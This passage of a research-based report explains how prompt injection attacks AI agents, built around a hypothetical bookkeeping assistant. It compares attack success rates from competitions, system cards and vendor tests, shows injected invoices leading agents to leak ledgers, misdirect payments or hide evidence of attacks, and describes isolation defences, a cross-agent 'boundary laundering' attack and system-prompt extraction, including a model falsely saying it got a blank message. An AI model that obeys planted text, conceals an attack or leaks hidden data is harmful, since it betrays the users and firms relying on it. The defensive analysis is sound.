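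Testers also report success within *k* attempts, the chance that an attacker who gets *k* tries at a scenario succeeds at least once. This equals the per-attempt rate at *k* = 1 and, in the example, rises to the per-scenario rate of 10 per cent at *k* = 100.

An attack success rate also depends on the protections around the model, since some tests use the bare model and others use a product with its filters switched on. Whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive matters too: Meta SecAlign's failure rate was 5 per cent against fixed attacks and 96 per cent against adaptive ones.

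### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public test, a three-week competition run by the AI-security company Gray Swan with help from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. The 464 participants competed for prizes totalling $40,000. They made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks.

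Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had asked for something ordinary. The participant was given a harmful action to aim for and filled in one slot in an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

An attack normally had to pass two tests to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion was always that the answer gave no sign of the attack, and every score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the first test and two used only the second. Gray Swan required concealment because earlier research had largely ignored it, even though a user who sees an ordinary reply has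 no reason to look for an attack.

This rule lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and passed the second test in about 53 per cent of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5 per cent, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5 per cent, but only 24 per cent of its harmful actions passed the second test, so its rate of harmful actions was roughly four times the published rate. If the bookkeeping assistant emailed the ledger to a thief and mentioned this in its report to the clerk, the attack would count as a failure in the competition even though the thief had the ledger.

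An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. Participants could try a text, look at the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The published rates are successes divided by all attempts, which gives 3.2 per cent overall. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8 per cent.

Opus 4.5 is also an example of how much per-attempt and per-scenario rates can differ. Only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one succeeded in all 37. Across all models, attacks on tool-using agents worked most often, at 4.82 per cent, followed by computer use at 3.13 per cent and coding at 2.51 per cent. The bookkeeping assistant is a tool-using agent.

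Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what a single malicious message can do, because real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which action to request. Real attackers do know less than the participants did, but the rates average over everyone who entered, skilled or not, so a firm attacked by one of the most skilled participants would face a much higher rate. One participant wrote a template telling the model that it was inside a simulation, and with small changes the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

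The team also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. They worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates were far higher than in the competition because the list contained only attacks that had already worked on some model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, but none of those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models therefore makes a strong model look safer than it is.

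### Developers' figures by surface

Developers publish their own rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built as a successor to the competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked across several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 per cent on a single attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15, although OpenAI had trained the model against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

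Those attacks come from a fixed list. Anthropic also used stronger attackers on three surfaces, or kinds of environment in which an agent works. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Scenarios | Tries at each | Attempts that succeed | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeed with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
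|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

The three attackers were not equally prepared. For computer use, Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, trained directly on the test scenarios. For coding, it had trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. Tool use, the surface that matters most to the bookkeeping company, has the least evidence. Anthropic tested it only as part of Gray Swan's benchmark, so it has no row in the table.

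In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes that inspected each tool result before the model acted on it. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic builds these safeguards into its own products. For a company that writes its own harness around the bare model, the figures without safeguards are the better starting point, unless it adds similar ones.

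The word "safeguards" can also mean different things in different cards. Opus 4.8 failed on 31.5 per cent of browser attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat reported from the May card that safeguards cut this to 0.5 per cent, while the July card gives 0.08 per cent for the same model with auto mode.

A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 2.6 per cent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, close to Opus 5's rate, but 29.7 per cent of single attempts against it succeeded in the browser without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher rate than both on the benchmark, at 5.9 per cent, but a lower rate than both in the browser, at 0.93 per cent.

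The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. The injection tests show no such decline, so the problem presumably arises in a situation they don't cover. That situation may be text pasted into user messages, such as a supplier's email that a clerk copies into the chat. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" and omits the card's qualification.

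When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, it sent requests blocked by a classifier to the older Opus 4.8, as its products do. The results therefore describe the two models and the classifier combined. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the budget model, Haiku 5.5, resisted adaptive attacks on coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's frontier models. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly in graphical computer use, which the bookkeeping assistant doesn't need.

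Comparing developers is harder still. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI published a robustness score, where higher is better, and readers can't convert it into an attack success rate within 15 attempts on another company's scenarios.

### A security vendor's test

*FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI-security services, covers more recent models from several developers. PromptArmor started with tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and planted attacks modelled on real ones its researchers had found. It gave every model five tries per case at a medium effort setting.

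| Model | Attacks that succeed | Margin (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error leave the order of neighbouring models near the top uncertain, but the gap between them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be due to chance. PromptArmor advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates against every provider's models, so it has an interest in high numbers, while Anthropic has an interest in low ones. Both tests still put Opus 5 well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

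Opus 5's failure rate differs between the two benchmarks. It was 10.0 per cent when attackers had five tries here, and 2.0 per cent when they had 15 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The longer tasks, the different attacks or the effort setting could each explain the gap. The bookkeeping company cannot simply take either number as its own risk.

### From 15 attempts to 1,000

An attacker who can send invoices for months gets far more than 15 tries. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

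1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For Opus 5, a 2.0 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts means that all 15 fail with probability 0.98. The fifteenth root of 0.98 is about 0.99865, so *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is about 0.13 per cent. Under the formula, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 74 per cent.

Published results show that this calculation overestimates attack success. The next table applies the formula to the measured rate for a single attempt and compares the result with the rate that testers measured. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and refer to an older Gray Swan benchmark. The Opus 4.6 figures, for computer use without safeguards, come from VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card. Newer models have replaced both of these models.

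| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. If scenario *i* has chance *p*ᵢ of success on each attempt, the chance of success within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ over all the scenarios. Attacks tend to succeed on the easy scenarios in the first few attempts, so later gains must come from the harder ones. The curve therefore rises quickly and then flattens, and it is never higher than it would be if every scenario had the average chance.

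The Opus 4.6 result looks like a case of this. The February figures were 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them, which match 11 and 8 out of 14. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, all 200 attempts failed in each of three scenarios without safeguards.

Successful attacks on Opus 5 were even more concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, attackers succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All of those successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5 per cent. If the scenarios within each setting had been equally hard, attackers with the same overall success rates would have succeeded at least once in about 9 of the 14 scenarios in computer use, 27 of the 40 in coding and 40 of the 129 in the browser, but they did so in only 1, 13 and 11 respectively.

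The 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 could lead to very different rates after 1,000 attempts. The rate would stay at 2 per cent if attacks always succeeded in 2 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, but would reach 74 per cent if all scenarios were equally hard. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could achieve a higher rate than either. In the competition, successes against several models began to climb faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a working method and were reusing it.

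An average attack success rate doesn't show whether the furniture maker's invoice task resembles the one weak computer-use scenario or the thirteen that resisted attack. The company needs to know this partly because it affects which protections help. A cap on attempts greatly reduces the risk if an attack succeeds once in a thousand tries, but does little if it succeeds on the second or third.

### Beyond the test set

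After Opus 5 with auto mode withstood every attack in all 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder ran the headline "Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection". The result is strong evidence that successful attacks are rare, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about one time in twenty. Treating the 1,290 attempts as separate trials would give an upper limit much lower than 2.3 per cent, but ten attempts at one scenario provide less information than one attempt at each of ten scenarios.

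Even the 2.3 per cent applies only to attacks like those in the test. A commissioned test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) later reported a targeted attack that worked 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample. A confidence interval doesn't cover attack methods missing from the test, because it accounts only for chance in the selection of cases.

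Public benchmarks also leave out the deployer's own tools. None of these tests used the bookkeeping company's ledger export, its system prompt or the layout of its clients' invoices. The company can run its own test, but to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in a hundred of its workflows would fail, it would need to run about 300 varied scenarios without any attack succeeding. Even then, the result would apply only to the attackers it had hired.

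Finally, an attack success rate counts every success equally, however much harm it does. In the competition, hiding a deadline email counted as much as planting a backdoor in a company's software. Suppose two bookkeeping assistants each receive 100 malicious payment requests. The first obeys 2 per cent of them, but its payment tool refuses any transfer above $1,000, so its expected loss is at most $2,000. The second obeys only 0.2 per cent but can pay out a client's entire balance of $250,000, so its expected loss can reach $50,000. The second assistant has the lower attack success rate, but its maximum expected loss is 25 times as high.

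## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Training and filtering make a model less likely to follow planted text. A deployer can also design the software so that following it has little effect. This approach, called isolation by design, lets untrusted text fill in values, such as the amount on an invoice, but not choose actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for restricted agents that can still do useful work.

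### A planner and a reader

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. It divides the assistant's work between two language models and ordinary software called the orchestrator. The planner, which Willison called the privileged model, receives the clerk's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The reader, or quarantined model, receives the untrusted text and has no tools. The orchestrator runs the tool calls and moves data between the two models.

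The orchestrator stores each of the reader's answers under a name, such as $AMOUNT, and gives the planner only the name, so the planner can refer to an answer without receiving its content. The planner can request a payment of $AMOUNT, and the orchestrator fills in the number when it makes the call.

If the hidden paragraph in the timber supplier's invoice takes over the reader model, the reader may return a wrong amount. It cannot export the ledger because it has no tools, and it cannot pass the paragraph to the planner because the planner receives only a name. In this design, the orchestrator decides which model receives which text, and nothing in an invoice can change that. Training-based separation instead relies on one model to treat two kinds of text differently.

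### CaMeL turns the request into a program

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) is a working version of this pattern. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program for the task. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the deployer's policies and stops any call that breaks one.

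The clerk at the furniture maker asked the assistant to enter the week's invoices and pay what is due. In simplified form, the planner might write this:

```
for message in inbox.read(this_week):
    invoice = reader("Find supplier, amount, due date", message)
    ledger.enter(invoice)
    if invoice.due_date <= today:
        account = suppliers.find(invoice.supplier).account
        bank.pay(account, invoice.amount)
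```

The planner finishes this program before any tool fetches the mail. When the reader later receives the hidden paragraph, it can return only a supplier, an amount and a date. No line of the program exports the ledger or sends an email, and nothing in an invoice can add one, so the theft fails even without a policy.

Policies matter when the request itself involves sending something. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to email the ledger to the auditors at the address in their latest message:

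```
book = ledger.export()
    # permitted readers: the firm's staff, its auditors
found = inbox.search("auditors")
    # source: inbox, untrusted
address = reader("Find the auditors' address", found)
email.send(to=address, attachment=book)
    # BLOCKED: recipient is not a permitted reader of book
```

The search returns the fraudulent invoice because its hidden text mentions auditors, and the reader extracts the attacker's address. The clerk wanted every one of these steps, but the address is wrong. Just before `email.send` runs, the interpreter checks the recipient against the people allowed to read the ledger and blocks the call. This check is stricter than limiting the email tool to a contact list, because the timber supplier is a contact but isn't allowed to read the ledger.

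CaMeL's planner writes the program in advance, so it must already know the format of each tool's output, which an ordinary agent can work out by looking at the output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool in their tests. They regard this as a modest, one-time job.

### Labels and how they spread

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES around it. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. If the assistant derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* gets the join of their labels, written

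ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

The join of two labels is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the intersection of the two lists of readers. If the clerk, the owner and the accountant may read the ledger, and the owner, the accountant and the bank may read a loan agreement, then only the owner and the accountant may read a summary of both.

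FIDES uses these labels to check two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and the values in it are trusted. Data may leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers. The second policy limits what an injection can leak, but it does not stop the injection from influencing a tool call.

Labels spread quickly because any part of a language model's context can influence its answer. The software cannot determine which parts did, so it gives the answer the join of every label in the context. After an ordinary agent reads one email, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy forbids every payment.

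FIDES also gives a tool's result the labels of the values passed to the tool. In the invoice program, the account number comes from the firm's own supplier list, but the program looks it up using a name from an invoice, so FIDES labels the number untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted account number would then block the payment, even though the number is correct.

FIDES slows the spread by hiding data selectively. If part of a tool's result would make the planner's context untrusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and leaves the rest visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query the reader about it. It can also open the variable to see the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what it can do.

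The planner can also ask a question whose answer must be yes or no. FIDES adds the type of answer to the label, so a policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted email where it would block free text. A yes or no carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, so neither can hold an injected instruction. An attacker can still cause harm by influencing the answer, for example if the question is whether to pay an invoice today.

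### Simpler patterns

Many assistants can manage without an interpreter or labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, and their code-then-execute pattern is the one CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, through tool results |
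| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any results arrive | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | A planner handles names for data that only a reader sees | The values the reader extracts |
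| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, which then runs on untrusted data | The values, and which of the program's branches run |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The query |

Context minimisation defends against direct injection. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the software deletes the message before the model writes its reply, so the instruction is gone when the model states a price.

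In the map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. A model examines each file separately and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that the model wrongly counts as an invoice, but could achieve the same result by submitting a fake invoice. The malicious file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

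### What isolation costs on AgentDojo

Most researchers measure these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It also has 35 attacker goals, each injected into something the agent reads. Testers pair each task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 949 pairs in the current version. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

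CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collected these figures in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

Costa and colleagues tested hiding and policy checks separately, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the number of successful attacks after they removed cases that AgentDojo had misjudged.

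| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Basic with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, but they halved the basic agent's output because its context became untrusted early. Hiding recovered about eight points of that loss. Hiding without policies let 21 attacks through, because the planner could still open a variable and act on the text inside.

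A loss of 34 points is large, though part of it is due to the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the reader. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with policies grew to 16 points. Narisetty and colleagues give no headline figure for FIDES's token use. Costa and colleagues say they had not tried to make the system efficient, and that calls to the reader add turns, delay and tokens.

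Other failures were intended. About 44 per cent of the bank tasks depend on data, meaning that the right tool calls depend on what earlier calls return, so no fixed sequence can solve them. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks depend on data in this way. The bookkeeping assistant does both kinds of work, so an average over all four settings is a poor guide to its likely losses.

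Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing defended agents with undefended ones, because real products rarely let an undefended agent make payments or delete files without a person approving each consequential action. They argue that it is fairer to measure how much an agent can finish without asking. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks alone, and FIDES finished 50.1 per cent. Their own version, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. This is a good argument for FIDES over constant approval prompts, but it won't persuade a deployer whose agent already acts without approval.

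### Exactly what is guaranteed

CaMeL fixes the possible sequences of tool calls before any untrusted text arrives, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Untrusted text cannot add calls to the program, but it can affect which of the program's branches runs, so an attacker who writes an earlier due date on an invoice gets it paid sooner. If the deployer has written policies, every call that runs also satisfies them.

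FIDES guarantees what its designers call explicit secrecy, which means that tool calls do not copy confidential data to places where an outsider could see it. The choice of calls may still reveal something about the data. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the firm's balance exceeds $10,000, the supplier can infer from receiving the email that the balance is above that amount, however the email is worded. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read a secret.

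Both guarantees depend on the user, the planner and the tools being trustworthy, and on the labels and policies being correct. A clerk who pastes a supplier's email into the request breaks the first condition, because the planner receives the email as the clerk's own words. Labelling failures can be harder to notice. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

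The interpreter also has to track every dependency, and CaMeL's doesn't. For example, a program might set `urgent` to false and change it to true only if an invoice contains a request for quick payment. If it contains no such request, the change never runs, and the interpreter may still label `urgent` as trusted even though the invoice determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute this finding to Garby and colleagues. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two ways to leak information through the system's behaviour, one of which works by triggering errors.

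None of this covers what the assistant tells the clerk. A poisoned document can produce a false summary without any improper tool call.

### The 2026 tests

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, compared CaMeL and FIDES with the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Those twelve had also looked strong against fixed lists of attacks, and nobody had put CaMeL or FIDES through the same independent, adaptive testing.

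Their own experiment covered only Progent, which checks individual tool calls against rules that a language model writes. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack written to persuade the rule-writing model that the malicious step was harmless succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. Task completion fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers concede that the persuasive attack's politer wording probably made the agent less inclined to comply, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Progent and almost none about CaMeL.

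Rewording an invoice cannot influence CaMeL's planner, because the planner never sees the invoice. An attacker would instead look for a place where one of its assumptions fails, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found one in October 2026, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. In their demonstration, a user asks an orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrating agent includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, whose planner treats the whole request as trusted instructions and writes a program that sends both the Slack message and the email.

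All three agents were running CaMeL correctly, but the untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next. The researchers call this failure boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They then split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models without security policies. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so this fixed list of attacks is too easy to show a benefit for the strongest models.

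The effect on task completion was clearer. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. Once a deployer has accepted the loss from CaMeL, protecting the boundaries between agents adds little to it. If the bookkeeping company gives one agent the inbox and another the payments, it should protect the boundary between them.

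### A false account number

An attacker can leave out the hidden paragraph and change only the bank account printed on the invoice. The sequence of calls is still correct, because the assistant is supposed to make a payment. The invoice program above happens to be safe because it looks up the account in the supplier list. If the planner had written `bank.pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)`, the money would have gone to the attacker without violating control-flow integrity, and only a policy on the account number could have stopped the payment.

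Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *ROPE* for values like this. The deployer first lists the sensitive parameters of every tool, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each a default rule. For each task, a language model that sees only trusted input may adjust the rules. An ordinary program then checks every sensitive call. Depending on the rule, the account number must appear in one of these places:

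- the user's request or the user's own identity details
- content from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- protected fields in the user's own records.

ROPE checks the account number against these sources, regardless of how the agent found it. It therefore accepts an account from the supplier list even if the agent searched for a name it took from an invoice. This avoids the problem of spreading labels in FIDES. ROPE guarantees that a value found only in text an attacker can write will not reach a parameter guarded in this way, provided that the platform identifies senders correctly, the protected records stay free of attacker-supplied data and the deployer's list of sensitive parameters is complete.

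The same rule can block payment of a genuine bill. In one test, the user asks the agent to visit an electricity company's website, fetch the bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE blocks the payment because a forged number in the bill would have the same origin as the real one. Of the 96 harmless tasks that failed after a refusal by ROPE, 83 had this problem. The bookkeeping company would face it with every new supplier until somebody confirmed the account and added it to the records.

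An attacker may still steer a payment to the wrong supplier on the list, or inflate the amount, since ROPE cannot trace a figure that the agent calculates. Someone who hijacks a mailbox can also pass the sender check, because the platform correctly reports the address but cannot detect who is using it.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) does without the model that sets rules for each task. Its check relies on the structure of tool results, where an email's sender or a payment's recipient has its own field and an injection usually sits in free text. The check accepts a target if the user named it, or if it appeared in such a field and nowhere in the free text. A local model may reverse some refusals. When tested alone, that model approved a transfer to the attacker's account in a "pay the bill" task. *SPILLWAY* prevents this with a filter that removes announcements of changed payment details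 and bars the local model from approving any account in the removed text.

SPILLWAY then recorded no diverted actions under AgentDojo's standard attack, but 1.4 per cent of a new set of bank attacks, which had been optimised against a different defence, succeeded. The filter matches patterns of wording, so an attacker's choice of words matters again. In the same study, ROPE let through 4.8 per cent of the Slack attacks, whereas its designers had reported 0.2 to 0.3 per cent on a different benchmark. Each team's design did better in its own tests, and neither set of figures is enough to establish which is safer.

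### When a document determines the next step

The clerk told the assistant to do what the landlord's email asked, but a planner that never sees the email cannot write a program for that request. This limitation shows in Ma and colleagues' tests, where CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks often require replanning partway through.

FIDES can handle some of these requests by having the reader look at the email and choose from a restricted list, such as "send rent receipt", "schedule payment" and "none of these". The reader cannot select the landlord's additional request for the payroll file because it is not on the list. An attacker can still cause any listed action to be chosen, so the list should contain only actions that the company could tolerate happening at the wrong time.

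Prudentia instead lets the user vouch for a whole document. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, its label changes to trusted and the agent can do all ten, whereas approving each action would take ten prompts. However, a careless user may endorse a document that contains a harmful request, and their tests could not measure this risk because they included no careless users. If a clerk endorses the landlord's email because of the rent receipt, the payroll request also becomes trusted. If the assistant had to ask separately before sending the payroll file, the clerk could refuse.

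ROPE lets the agent read the email and change its plan, and checks only the sensitive values in each call. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, it reduced the attack success rate from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent. Because the agent can change its plan, ROPE cannot offer CaMeL's guarantee about actions. An injection may still cause an unwanted call if every sensitive value in it comes from an accepted source.

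*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the plan change during the task. The main agent has a separate worker process each tool result, and the worker may return only data in a prescribed format. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19 per cent, and further checks reduced it to 0.78 per cent. The agent completed 64.4 per cent of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 63.5 per cent it completed without the defence. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the shorter context, which leaves the main agent less irrelevant text to work through. Attacks still succeed occasionally, so AGENTSYS greatly reduces the risk but does not provide CaMeL's guarantee.

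The bookkeeping company can use different designs for different tasks. The weekly invoice run follows the same steps whatever the invoices contain, so a fixed program that pays only accounts already in the records suits it. For a request such as "do what this email asks", the assistant could read the email freely but wait for the clerk to approve each payment or message.

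## Secrets and hidden instructions

The bookkeeping assistant's context contains more than the clerk sees on the screen, and people use the word "hidden" for three kinds of information. The first is text that simply isn't displayed, such as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the assistant's saved notes. The second is data the clerk isn't allowed to see, such as the directors' salaries. The third is credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that make a bank or a database accept a request. An attacker who reads the system prompt learns how the assistant works, whereas the disclosure of the salaries is itself the harm. If the attacker reads a bank key, they can use it from any computer until somebody cancels it.

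### Why text in the context is not secret

Deployers put text in the context to change the model's answers, so anyone who can ask questions and compare the answers can learn something about that text. A customer who keeps asking a sales assistant for discounts can find its lowest price without seeing the instruction that sets it. Nobody could guess a random bank key this way, but the key can still leak. The model has to copy the key into a tool call to use it, and a model that can do that can also copy it into a reply. Training can make such replies rare but cannot rule them out.

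Searching every reply for the exact hidden text catches only plain copies. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who ask for the text in encoded or structured form, and counts it as a breach if they obtain fragments they can piece together. Tool calls can also leak private context. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the attacker supplies a malicious tool described as needing private context to work correctly, so that the agent includes that context in the call.

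Telling a model to keep hidden text secret does not stop the text from influencing its answers. *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test of Anthropic's Claude by Pliny the Liberator, who is known for jailbreaks. Pliny put the sentence "I like turtles" inside a hidden tag that accompanies each user message. Claude replied twice that it had received a blank message. Pliny then asked it to guess which animal he liked, and it answered "turtle".

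If the harness loads a payroll file containing the directors' salaries and the system prompt tells the model not to discuss them with clerks, the salaries stay secret only if the model follows that instruction. The harness should instead check the clerk's permissions before it fetches the file. If the clerk lacks permission, the model never receives the salaries and so can't reveal them.

### From prompt leakage to hidden context

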